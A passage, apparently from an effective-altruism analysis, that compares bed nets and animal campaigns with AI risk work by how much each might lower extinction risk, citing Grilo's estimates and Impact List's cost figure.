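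The gap would shrink much further if health or animal work changed the probability of extinction. Grilo suggested judging every cause by its effect on that probability when the far future dominates. Faster growth in poor countries might make the world more stable or might speed up dangerous technology. Rethink Priorities mentions that animal campaigns could lead people to care about more kinds of beings, which might affect how a powerful civilisation behaves. Grilo gave perhaps 90% odds that the Long-Term Future Fund's effect on extinction risk per dollar is less than 10¹⁰ times that of GiveWell's charities, and didn't know whether the charities raise or lower the risk. To match AI work at *Impact List*'s price, bed nets would have to lower extinction risk by about 5 billionths for every life they save. That seems unlikely, but nobody has tried to measure it. If the true effect were a hundredth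 as large, AI work would be a hundred times as cost-effective as nets for a risk-neutral donor.
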